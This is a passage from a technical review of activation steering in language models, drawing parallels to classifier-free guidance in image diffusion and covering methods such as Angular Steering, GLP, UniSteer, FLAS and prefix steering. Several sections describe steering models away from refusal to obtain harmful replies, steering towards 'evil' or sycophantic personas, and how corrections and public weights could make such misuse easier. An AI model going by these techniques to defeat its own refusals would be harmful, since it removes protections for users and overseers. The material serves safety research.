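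Length still has an indirect effect, because later layers add their outputs to the steered state. If a later layer adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to the state, it turns a state of length 10 by 27°, but a state of length 17.9 by only 16°. An overlong state therefore reduces the influence of everything later layers compute, including what they compute from the prompt.

*Angular Steering* avoids this by rotating the hidden state. The method works in a plane with two perpendicular axes. The first axis, b₁, is the refusal direction. The second, b₂, comes from the main way in which refusal directions differ between layers. The method removes the part of h that lies in this plane, h_P, and puts back a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

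h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The setting is now an angle instead of a coefficient, so it doesn't depend on how long hidden states are at a given layer. The formula also limits how far h can move to 2‖h_P‖ at any angle, so a state with little of its length in the plane hardly changes.

The experiments tested rotations in 10-degree steps on 104 harmful requests, using six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the models refused often over one range of angles and gave more harmful answers over the opposite range, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. At angles in between, some replies began reluctantly and then complied, while others redirected the user to something harmless. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

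Scores on small versions of six benchmarks mostly stayed near those of the unsteered models, though Qwen2.5-3B did clearly worse between 160° and 280°. The tests have only 100 questions each, so they cannot detect small losses.

Rotating every hidden state also made the two smallest models incoherent over wide ranges of angles. Rotation does not change the length of the states, so preserving length is not enough to keep a model coherent. An adaptive version that rotates only states already pointing towards refusal kept perplexity lower and more stable.

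The resemblance to APG seems to be a coincidence. *Angular Steering* justifies rotation by the normalisation layers in transformers, which remove most of the effect of a change in length, and it cites an earlier length-preserving method for language models, Householder Pseudo-Rotation. APG discards changes in length because they appear as excess contrast in images.

Activation capping resembles clipping instead. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in hidden states that separates a chatbot's usual assistant persona from other characters. Capping sets a minimum τ for how far the state extends along this direction. With v̂ for the direction rescaled to length 1:

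h′ = h + max(0, τ − v̂ᵀh) · v̂

For v̂ = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the state (1.5, 4) becomes (2, 4), and the state (3, 1) stays the same. Lu and colleagues set the limit based on the range seen in ordinary replies. They report that capping made harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks less common while largely preserving capabilities. Capping only partly resembles Imagen's rule, because thresholding repairs the side effects of guidance, whereas capping is itself the intervention.

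### A diffusion model trained on hidden states

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts its method from SDEdit, an image-editing technique that adds noise to a crudely edited picture and lets a diffusion model remove it. The noise hides the flaws of the edit, and the model fills in realistic detail while keeping the overall content.

To do the same for steering, they trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from a Llama model reading web text. They call it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). It handles one token at a time and covers only the middle layer. The correction has four steps:

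1. Add the steering vector to the hidden state as usual.
2. Standardise the result, so that each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary text, and mix it half and half with random noise.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model.
4. Undo the standardisation and pass the result to the next layer.

Mixing in more noise gives the diffusion model more freedom to change the state.

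Nobody can judge a hidden state by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, to compare generated states with real ones. For Llama 1B, the distance was 0.53 for the largest GLP, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real states. It was 1.99 for states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAE did worse even though it started from real states, while GLP started from pure noise.

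The correction makes the model's predictions worse even when there is no steering to correct. When Luo and colleagues passed unsteered hidden states of Llama 8B through the noising and denoising steps, the model's cross-entropy rose by 0.051. It rose by 0.086 in the chat version of the model, which GLP had not been trained on. The corresponding increases for an SAE were 0.198 and 0.222.

A simplified case shows what the correction does to a push. Suppose that hidden states follow a bell curve with standard deviation s along the direction of the push, and that the diffusion model is exact. On average, the correction then keeps this share of the push:

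s / √(s² + 1)

The correction keeps 95% of the push if ordinary states vary a lot along its direction (s = 3), 71% if s = 1, and only 10% if s = 0.1. It therefore mostly removes the parts of a push that lie in directions where hidden states vary little.

### Fluency against concept strength

Luo and colleagues tested GLP on 500 randomly chosen SAE features in Llama 8B. Each feature is a direction with a written description, such as "terms related to scientific testing methods". They steered the model along each feature at various strengths, and a judge model scored the output from 0 to 2 for fluency and for the presence of the concept. At the same level of fluency, the model expressed the concept more strongly with GLP's correction than without it. For the scientific testing feature, uncorrected steering produced an endlessly repeated phrase, while corrected steering produced a readable but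 odd sentence.

They also steered the chat version of Llama 8B with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, in this case evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used 200 replies for each trait at every setting. For all three traits, GLP again produced more of the trait at the same fluency. GLP had learned only from the base model's hidden states, so these results show that its correction transferred to the chat model, despite the added cross-entropy.

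For the evil persona, corrected steering at α = 3 was as fluent as uncorrected steering at α = 2. This is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems, because the correction also shrinks the push. In the simplified case with s = 1, it shrinks a push of 3 to about 2.1, which alone would make the text about as fluent as at α = 2. The comparison at matched fluency is better evidence, because a correction that only shrank the push would do no better there than lowering α. Both sets of replies scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so strongly steered text was still poor with GLP.

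The benefit grew with the size of the correction model. Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for Llama 1B and found that the training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the amount of computation. Each 60-fold increase in C halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. Steering towards positive sentiment improved along with the loss. They measured this trend only where the push was at least as long as the average hidden state, because GLP helped most there. A developer who steers gently should expect a smaller benefit.

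GLP doesn't take the rest of the text or the original hidden state as input, so it could return a state that is normal for web text but wrong for the sentence in progress. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving GLP the clean hidden state as an extra input could reduce this loss of information.

### Flows that replace the fixed vector

GLP corrects a steering vector after it is added. Two other methods instead train a network to move the hidden state from start to finish. Each network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which the state should move at each moment. The idea comes from flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into data by following such a velocity.

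*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching to train this network on hidden states paired with written descriptions, such as "Be helpful". To steer, it runs the flow backwards partway towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the target behaviour. More information about the original state can survive because the backward run replaces the random noise that GLP adds.

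UniSteer also applies classifier-free guidance to hidden states, with the written description as the prompt. The network therefore uses the current state to recompute the difference, as in image guidance but unlike ordinary steering. Shi and colleagues tried guidance scales from 5 to 70, and the best value varied with the model and task.

The persona test averaged scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, UniSteer scored 78 and difference-of-means steering scored 28. On Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer scored 82 and difference-of-means steering scored 81. The average includes only replies with a coherence score above 40, so it doesn't measure how many replies became incoherent.

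On TruthfulQA, UniSteer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 85.9 to 90.8, while difference-of-means steering lowered it to 81.5. UniSteer also raised the scores of the two smaller models, but another method did better. On writing tasks with up to five rules, UniSteer did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's performance. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing activations can disturb a model that already follows its instructions, especially under strong guidance.

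Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train their flow differently. Their method, FLAS, starts from the current hidden state h and moves it in N small steps towards a concept c:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T / N) · velocity(hₖ, time, c)

The total time T sets the strength. If the velocity depended only on the concept, the steps would add up to a single fixed push, and T would be the ordinary coefficient α. Because the network recomputes the velocity at each step, the path can bend and differ between tokens. Jin and colleagues compare this control over strength to that in classifier-free guidance, although this method doesn't extrapolate between two predictions.

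The AxBench benchmark uses a judge model to score steered text for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores runs from 0 to 2. On concepts outside its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. Its lead in Gemma-2-9B was small, at 1.113 against 1.091. Difference-of-means vectors scored only 0.178 and 0.322 in the two models, even on concepts with training examples.

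FLAS also stayed fairly stable at high strengths. It was trained with T up to 2, and its instruction-following and fluency scores stayed high up to T = 4, while three other methods collapsed as their strengths increased. Using three steps instead of one raised the score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.837 to 1.015, but going from three to ten added almost nothing.

| Method | What the network learns | What sets the strength | Link to image research |
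|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | Which hidden states occur on web text | The steering coefficient and the amount of noise | Adapts SDEdit |
| UniSteer | Which hidden states go with a description | The length of the backward run and the guidance scale | Uses flow inversion and CFG |
| FLAS | Which movements lead to the desired text | The total time T | Draws on flow matching |

FLAS learns by applying the ordinary next-token loss to the steered model's predictions. This training doesn't explicitly require steered states to resemble ordinary ones, so FLAS's stability doesn't prove that text stays coherent because the states stay in their usual range. The network may have learned which unusual states the later layers can handle.

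### Whether unusual states cause breakdown

People often attribute breakdown to steering moving hidden states off the activation manifold, meaning outside their usual range. A strict version of this claim is easy to prove but explains little. Each prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could make a numbered list of all possible prompts and the one hidden state each produces for its last token at a given layer.

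Each real number α gives a different steered state h + α · v, and the real numbers, unlike prompts, can't all be put in a numbered list. So if someone picks α at random from an interval, the probability is 1 that the steered state matches no prompt's state. The map from prompts to hidden states is therefore non-surjective, meaning it doesn't reach every point in the space.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which complicates the argument slightly. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits. There are therefore fewer prompts of up to about 3,800 tokens than storable states, but for longer prompts, counting alone can't rule out a match.

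A state that no prompt can produce isn't necessarily harmful. The proof covers α = 0.001 as well as α = 5, but the smaller push barely changes the output. GLP's corrected states almost certainly match no prompt either, yet they give more fluent text than uncorrected states at the same concept strength. Distance from ordinary states is a more plausible cause of problems than the lack of an exactly matching prompt.

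The proof matters for safety testing because a harmful reply from a steered model doesn't mean that some prompt would produce the same reply. We can't rule out such a prompt either, since one could lead to a nearby state with the same output. Steering tests and prompt tests therefore can't replace each other.

A validity-decay model expresses the role of distance as a product:

useful replies(α) = S(α) · V(α)

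S is the share of coherent replies that show the behaviour, and V is the share of all replies that are coherent. S rises with the steering strength α, while V falls as the push moves hidden states away from their usual range. If S is 60% and V is 90% at a moderate strength, 54% of all replies are coherent and show the behaviour. If a stronger push raises S to 95% but lowers V to 20%, only 19% are coherent and show it.

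The product explains why a steering effect can peak and then disappear, as it did in Pinto's refusal experiments, but not why V falls. A large push could also reduce coherence by obscuring information about the prompt, even if every number in the hidden state stayed within normal limits.

Separating these causes requires an experiment that brings states back into range without weakening the concept. The tests of GLP come closest to this, and their results support the off-range explanation. However, GLP also adds fresh random noise at every token, which might interrupt repeated phrases by itself. A useful control would apply the same correction but reuse a single noise sample for every token.

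### Safety effects of the correction

A correction that pulls hidden states back towards normal can weaken a change made for safety. GLP learned from a base model's hidden states on web text, where chatbot refusals are presumably rare. If those hidden states vary little along the refusal direction, the correction would, by the simplified formula, remove most of a push towards refusal. The correction could also weaken refusals in an unsteered chat model, since it changes that model's hidden states too.

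The experiments by Luo and colleagues covered sentiment, SAE features and three unwanted personas, so they don't show how the correction affects refusal. A first test would be to apply the correction to an unsteered chat model and count how many harmful requests it still refuses. A second would be to steer towards refusal with and without the correction, and compare refusal rates at the same level of coherence.

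There is more direct evidence for the opposite risk, that correction could also help harmful steering. In persona tests by Luo and colleagues, GLP made the evil persona stronger at the same fluency, though they judge its safety risks to be minimal because it generates only hidden states, not images or text. Breakdown currently limits harmful steering, as it did at high strengths in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. A correction that delays breakdown could make more harmful replies usable.

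Text-controlled steering also reduces the skill needed for misuse. UniSteer's training data include the description "Be evil", so a user could ask for that behaviour without building a vector. Shi and colleagues recommend that future releases consider restricting unsafe descriptions and checking edited replies with separate safety classifiers or human reviewers. These measures can work when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they offer much less protection once the weights of both networks are public, because anyone who runs the model can remove them.

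## Schedules: when to apply the push

We can limit the damage from strong guidance or steering by correcting the state after each push, or by pushing only when it helps. Image researchers have tested many schedules for when to push, and most of their results favour the middle of sampling. This finding doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, because they have no noise level.

### Guiding only the middle steps

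Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, tested a very simple schedule. It applies full guidance between two noise levels and ordinary prompted sampling everywhere else:

γ(σ) = γ if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, otherwise 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the image. In their main models it starts at 80 and falls almost to 0.

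They first looked at a toy problem in which each image is a single number and the predictions are exact, so network errors can't cause the harm. The prompted distribution has two peaks. With γ = 6 at every noise level, almost no samples reached one of the peaks. Early in sampling, guidance pushed them away from the unprompted prediction and out of the region where noisy data occur. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought back both peaks, while turning it off at low noise levels changed little.

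This adds to the theory of Pavasovic and colleagues, in which early guidance settles a sample's class sooner and does no harm. Their theory treats each class as a single cluster. Real classes have several, such as malamutes in snow and malamutes indoors, and early guidance can also affect which of these a sample ends up in.

The same schedule worked on ImageNet at 512×512 pixels. The table compares each model's best constant guidance with its best interval. Lower FID is better.

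| Model | FID, constant | Best γ, constant | FID, interval | Best γ, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 |

EDM2-XXL did best with guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps, as the noise level σ fell from 1.61 to 0.19. The total guidance, measured by summing the guidance weight γ minus 1 over all steps, hardly changed, from 32 × 0.2 = 6.4 for constant guidance to 6 × 1.0 = 6.0 for the interval. The improvement in this model therefore came from the timing of guidance, not from using less of it.

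The interval mainly raised recall and had little effect on precision, so it made the images more varied without making them look worse. FID also became much less sensitive to γ. The best interval depends on the metric. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced FID with a similar distance based on a newer network, the best interval for EDM2-XXL moved to higher noise levels, between 0.60 and 5.00.

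They also tried to locate the harmful steps by switching guidance on or off at a single step in each test. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over several consecutive steps. A developer who tests a steering vector at one token position at a time could also underestimate its harm.

For Stable Diffusion XL, the interval was chosen by eye, and half of the steps were guided at γ = 16. Strong guidance at every step had made the images for each prompt converge on a few "templates" with oversaturated colours. Limiting guidance to the interval kept much of the variety and reduced the saturation. Starting guidance at a higher noise level made the layouts simpler, but starting it too late made the images cluttered and their colours bland. The upper noise limit is therefore a compromise, since some guidance at fairly high noise levels is useful.

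This fits experiments by Duan and colleagues in which the coarse part of the starting noise determined an image's composition. If guidance is off while the composition forms, different starting noises can still lead to different compositions.

### A schedule derived from theory

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for the distribution that guidance produces when the sampler adds no fresh noise. Guidance multiplies the ordinary prompted distribution by a correction:

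p_γ(x) ∝ p(x | c) · exp(−½ ∫ β(t) · (γ(t) − 1) · D(t) dt)

Here β(t) is the rate at which the training process adds noise at time t. D(t) depends on how the prompted and unprompted distributions differ along the sampling path that ends at x.

In the standard noise schedule, β rises from 0.1 at the clean end to 20 at the noisy end, so with constant γ the coefficient is about 200 times as large at the noisy end. Jiang and Ma argue that this puts too much guidance into the steps that determine layout and colour. The factor of 200 probably overstates the imbalance, because D(t) shrinks to zero at pure noise, where the prompted and unprompted distributions are the same.

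Their schedule, Distribution-Guided CFG (DG-CFG), divides the guidance by β(t) and adds two more factors:

γ(t) = 1 + C · (γ̄ − 1) · aₜ · bₜ² / β(t)

As before, aₜ and bₜ are the amounts of picture and noise in the image. The factor aₜ weakens guidance while the image is mostly noise, and bₜ² weakens it near the end, where small errors in the predicted noise become large errors in the direction of sampling. The constant C keeps the average strength over time at γ̄.

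For γ̄ = 7 and the noise schedule above, γ starts at about 1.1, reaches 6.7 halfway through sampling, peaks at about 16 roughly three-quarters of the way through, and then returns to 1. The theory thus also favours the middle steps, but with a smooth curve instead of sharp limits. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had tried smooth curves within their interval and found no improvement over a simple on-off rule.

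Jiang and Ma checked the formula on ten points in a circle, where the condition made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the rest. With constant guidance at γ = 9, the least common of the four appeared a tenth as often as the most common. With a version of the schedule that left out bₜ², the least common appeared 81% as often as the most common.

They then ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only eight sampling steps and gave every schedule the same total guidance. They computed FID from 1,000 images, so the values are much higher than those for ImageNet.

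| Schedule | FID, γ̄ = 3 | FID, γ̄ = 7 | FID, γ̄ = 15 | FID, γ̄ = 23 | Saturation, γ̄ = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 74.4 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 82.3 | 0.47 |
| Interval | 72.5 | 70.8 | 86.6 | 110.9 | 0.46 |
| DG-CFG | 77.3 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 0.33 |

Real photographs have a saturation of 0.33 on the same measure. DG-CFG made strong guidance much less harmful, but its best FID was no better than that of constant guidance. At γ̄ = 7, however, it produced more varied images at almost the same FID.

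The interval did best at γ̄ = 3 and worst from γ̄ = 7 upwards. Jiang and Ma used one fixed interval and raised γ inside it to keep the total equal. At γ̄ = 23, γ inside the interval was almost 38, applied over a few large steps. The result therefore doesn't refute the earlier ones, but it shows that an interval tuned for moderate guidance and many steps can fail under other conditions.

### Two time axes in a language model

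In an ordinary language model, a schedule can vary steering strength across tokens or layers, but neither is equivalent to the noise level in a diffusion model.

An image sampler can still revise the whole picture at later steps, whereas a language model adds a new token at each step and can't revise earlier ones. The image sampler also starts from pure noise, so it has little information about the picture beyond the prompt. Before a language model writes its first token, it has already computed hidden states for the entire request, and these often largely determine whether it will refuse.

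Layers resemble denoising steps more closely, because each one revises the same vector. But a hidden state in an early layer is not a noisy copy of the final one. Also, an image sampler runs the same network at every step, while each layer of a language model has its own weights and does a different part of the computation.

Later tokens can read a change only in the layers above it, so the choice of layer determines how far a push can spread. A brief push therefore has to enter at an early enough layer for later tokens to use it. However, in experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering at very early layers often favoured unrelated words. No general rule gives the best layer, so most researchers search for it.

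### Steering the first tokens and then stopping

Many steering methods add the vector at every token the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests a shorter intervention, Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt. A five-token version also adds it at the first four tokens of the reply.

They tested two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. In three tasks, they steered the model towards refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment or politeness. In the other two, they steered it towards giving its final answer to a mathematics problem inside a LaTeX box or as plain text. They measured loss of capability using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the other two.

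For each setting, they tried nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth, and four push strengths, which were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. Using 50 tuning examples, they picked the combination that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original capability score.

Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of continuous steering and preserved more capability. On OLMo 3 7B, extending the push beyond a short prefix made the model only modestly safer and reduced its capability further. A stronger push partly made up for steering fewer tokens, but under continuous steering it added little safety and greatly reduced capability.

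The results for answer formats are the most surprising. The brief push at the start still affected the format of the answer at the end, even though the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, mostly reasoning.

Steering also did better than a written instruction at producing refusals and plain-text answers. Instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already prefer to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them is easier to follow than one to use plain text.

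On OLMo 3 7B, they also compared Prefix Steering with constant steering, with linearly and exponentially decaying strengths, and with two adaptive methods. One sets the strength by how much of the behaviour a probe detects in the current hidden state. The other is Dynamic Activation Composition (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024).

Dynamic Activation Composition asks, before each token, how much steering would change the model's predictions. It runs the model without steering and at the maximum strength, keeps only the likeliest tokens, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

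αₜ = min(KL(unsteered ‖ steered), α_max)

Suppose that, at the start of a reply, the unsteered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and that steering reverses them. The KL divergence is 1.76, so the method steers strongly. After "Sorry, I can't", suppose the unsteered model gives "help" a probability of 0.9 and steering raises it to 0.95. The divergence is 0.02, so steering almost stops. Scalena and colleagues found that the strength was concentrated in the early tokens, much as in Prefix Steering, although the rule doesn't require this. Comparing the steered and unsteered predictions also takes extra computation at every token.

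Constant steering and the other schedules achieved more control than Prefix Steering in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering one token generally preserved more capability than steering five, but gave less control.

The experiment's design limits what a developer can conclude from it. The capability limit was loose, since a model that scored 50% could fall to 40%, while the loosest budget Raj tested was 5 points. The tested strengths were spaced by factors of ten, so the best setting for continuous steering may have fallen between two of them. The refusal test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often a brief push makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The tests also didn't cover long conversations, in which a user might press the model again after a refusal. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer texts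 and on tasks that need control at several stages.

A brief push can also work in the harmful direction. Cao and colleagues steered only while the model read the request and wrote its first three tokens, and this was enough to produce complete harmful replies.

### How one steered token can act like a prompt

Zhu and Zhu explain the lasting effect through attention. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight aⱼ and a value vⱼ, and outputs the weighted average:

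output = Σ aⱼ · vⱼ / Σ aⱼ

A token's attention weight depends on both its own hidden state and that of the token attending to it. An extra instruction at the end of the prompt adds new terms to the attention sum, while steering can only change the weights and values of tokens already in it.

For example, suppose the last token of a request has weight 1, the earlier tokens have a total weight of 2, and all of them have value 0. Adding an instruction token with weight 1 and value 4 gives an output of 4 / 4 = 1. Without the instruction token, changing the last token of the request to weight 2 and value 2 also gives (2 · 2) / 4 = 1, so the changed token has the same effect as the original last token and the instruction token together.

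They proved that a single vector can produce such a change exactly for one head and one reading token. The proof assumes that some change to the steered hidden state alters the steered token's weight without altering its value, and that the other hidden states stay fixed. Other reading tokens give different weights, so the match can fail for them, and the possible error grows in proportion to their distance from the states where the match is exact. Matching is also harder when the instruction is longer or when the same vector steers more positions. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern.

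The same analysis gives a rule for replacing a weak push at many positions with a strong push at one:

strength at one position = strength at many · (total attention to all of them / attention to the one)

If 128 steered positions together get 20 times as much attention as the last token of the prompt, then a push of 0.1 at each of them corresponds to a push of 2 at that token. Among the strengths tested, the one given by this rule most closely matched the attention output of continuous steering. But it isn't the best strength for behaviour, partly because imitating continuous steering could also reproduce the loss of capability it causes.

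The theorem describes a single attention head, and a vector that works for all heads at once may not exist. The vectors in the behavioural tests were ordinary averages that pointed only partly in the direction the theory requires. The proof therefore shows that one steered token can in principle imitate an instruction, but it doesn't show that Prefix Steering works for this reason.

A simpler explanation is that steering makes the model write "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows from that word. An experimenter could test this by letting the steered model pick its first token, then recomputing the prompt's hidden states without the vector and letting the model continue. The model should still refuse if the word causes the rest of the refusal, and go back to complying if the refusal depends on the changed hidden states.

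### Why early pushes hurt images and work on text

Guidance in the first steps makes images worse, but steering at the first token can be enough to control a reply, possibly because an early push commits the output to one course in both cases. This is undesirable for images, since pictures for the same prompt should have different compositions, but useful for refusals, since every reply to a dangerous request should be a refusal.

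There is good evidence that strong early guidance in image diffusion draws the images for each prompt towards a few templates. Removing it improved FID mainly by raising recall. The effect might be useful when every image should have the same layout.

The explanation is largely untested for text. Zhu and Zhu always chose the most probable token, so they couldn't measure variety. If the explanation is right, a brief early push towards joy should make a model's stories more alike, even though it leaves most of the tokens unsteered.

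"Early" also means different things in the two cases. Prefix Steering acts after the model has read the whole request and, by Zhu and Zhu's own analysis, resembles adding an instruction. The closest equivalent for an image model may be editing the prompt, which influences every denoising step, rather than raising γ at the first few. If so, there is no real reversal, because the two experiments changed different things.

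Results for both images and text show that a push can be shorter and stronger than usual. EDM2-XXL did best with fewer guided steps and a higher γ, and in text, a stronger push at one token could partly replace a weaker push at many. Harm could also build up in steered text much as it does in images, because under continuous steering each new token is pushed directly and is also affected by the hidden states of earlier steered tokens.

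### Models that write by removing masks

Masked diffusion language models offer a closer comparison, because they generate text by denoising it. A reply begins as a row of masks, placeholders for missing tokens. At each step the model predicts all the missing tokens but keeps only some of its predictions. The noise level is the share of tokens still masked. Most of these models never change a token once they have filled it in, so they have less chance to correct an early mistake than an image model.

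*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that steering the masked model LLaDA along the refusal direction affected behaviour most in the early denoising steps, especially in the first block of text, and at middle to late layers. LLaDA usually fills in a reply block by block from left to right, so the first block comes early in both the text and the denoising process. The finding fits both Prefix Steering and the idea of early commitment, but it doesn't show which schedule would best make a model refuse more often.

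Different properties of a text form at different times. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion language models with up to 8 billion parameters to track when the features for topic, sentiment and style became active during denoising. In MDLM, a small masked model, the topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the process, compared with about 27% to 35% for topic and style. In DREAM, which began as an ordinary left-to-right model, all three properties emerged in the last quarter. An early push would come too soon for them there, so a schedule has to suit the model as well as the behaviour.

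They turned these measurements into an adaptive schedule that divides denoising into blocks and steers each block in proportion to how much the relevant features normally grow in it. A simplified calculation suggests how much this could help. If only one of eight blocks responds to steering and a given push carries the same penalty in each, steering only that block produces √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much change as steering all eight equally for the same total penalty. If all blocks respond equally, adapting the schedule doesn't help.

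The table shows average results for steering one property at a time. The first number is a classifier's confidence, in percent, that the text has the property. The second is a judge model's fluency score from 1 to 5. The interval schedule follows the design of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

| Model | Unsteered | Constant | Interval | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.6 / 2.07 | 89.1 / 2.15 |
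| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 96.5 / 2.10 | 89.1 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 91.6 / 2.64 | 84.8 / 2.97 |
| DREAM | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 99.2 / 2.08 | 98.8 / 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule gave the most fluent steered text in all four models, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also lowered control by roughly 10 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the schedules at equal control, where the adaptive schedule had better quality than constant steering in 82% of comparisons and better quality than the interval schedule in 72%. At equal quality, it gave more control than constant steering in only 47% of comparisons, so a developer with a fixed quality requirement shouldn't expect a clear gain in control.

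Properties that emerged in a shorter burst gained more from adaptive timing, as the calculation predicted. The ranking matched the prediction exactly in three of the four models, although each ranking had only three properties.

### Learned schedules and late guidance

In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) trained a small network to choose the guidance strength γ, between 1 and 4, at 30 points during LLaDA's denoising. They applied CFG to the token scores instead of using a steering vector. The network received a reward only at the end, based on task success, fluency and, for some tasks, how well the text kept its original meaning. They then averaged the network's choices into one fixed schedule for each task.

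The learned schedule strengthened guidance through the early and middle steps and then weakened it when the task was to include a set of keywords or shorten a sentence to a target length. For changing the sentiment of a review, guidance started strong and then weakened, which matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that most sentiment features in LLaDA form at the start.

The comparison with hand-made schedules complicates this picture. The table gives success rates in percent.

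| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 32.8 |
| Linear increase | 73.8 | 85.4 | 98.6 | 38.0 |
| Linear decrease | 66.2 | 65.6 | 98.4 | 27.0 |
| Hump | 73.8 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 38.6 |
| Learned | 74.6 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 40.2 |

Nearly every attempt to make a positive review negative succeeded, so that column provides little evidence about timing. In the harder direction, from negative to positive, the hand-made decreasing schedule did worst. The learned schedule also decreased, so the decrease alone can't explain its success.

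Fluency may explain why the network learned a downward slope. In the harder direction, perplexity was 99 with the linear decrease and 301 with the linear increase. Early guidance gave more fluent text, but late guidance changed the sentiment more often, and the network was rewarded for both. The learned schedule reached a perplexity of 110 with the highest success rate of the five schedules. That late guidance changed the sentiment more often than early guidance is evidence against a simple version of the early-commitment explanation, which predicts that strong early guidance is also best for setting the sentiment.

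Theoretical work also supports late guidance in masked models. In *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly how a schedule affects a text of two tokens. If the model fills them in at different times, it samples the first under the early strength and the second under the later one. In their example, the combined result mostly reflected the later strength. Strong early guidance also concentrated the samples on too few outcomes. They therefore recommend weak guidance at the start and stronger guidance in the middle and at the end.

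They tested these schedules only on ImageNet pictures, which their model also generated from masks. FID improved when γ increased over time and worsened when it decreased. Since FID penalises a loss of variety, this fits the idea that committing early is harmful when outputs should differ. But image FID can't show whether early steering is best for refusal, where the decision shouldn't vary.

Rojas and colleagues also found that part of the harm in masked models comes from how people implement guidance. In some versions, guidance changes how fast the model fills in tokens as well as which tokens it chooses. The speed is multiplied by

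Z = Σ p(token | c)^γ · p(token)^(1 − γ)

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 with the prompt and 0.5 each without it. At γ = 3, the guided probabilities add up to Z, which is about 2.1. Halfway through a simple one-token process, the chance that the token is still masked is 24% instead of 50%, so the model has less time to use the surrounding text before it commits. Rescaling the guided probabilities to add up to 1 removes this effect, and doing so improved LLaDA's results on a mathematics benchmark at every guidance strength tested. An experiment on early guidance should make this correction first, because otherwise a problem caused by faster unmasking could be mistaken for an effect of when the guidance was applied.

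The difference that guidance amplifies also has a less certain meaning in these models. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, point out that one common method gets the unprompted prediction by replacing the prompt with masks, which a masked language model treats as text to fill in, not as an empty prompt. Their alternative needs no second prediction. It takes the output of attention heads that attend to distant text and amplifies the part that heads attending to nearby text can't reproduce.

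None of these experiments compares early and late pushes while measuring both control and variety in text. A direct test would apply the same refusal vector to one masked model in either the early or the late steps, keep the total push equal, and record how often the model refuses harmful requests. Repeating the comparison with a vector for joy, using a hundred stories from a single prompt, would show the effect on variety. If early commitment explains the difference between images and text, early steering should produce more refusals than late steering, and stories that are more alike.

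## Pushing away from unwanted behaviour, and only when it appears

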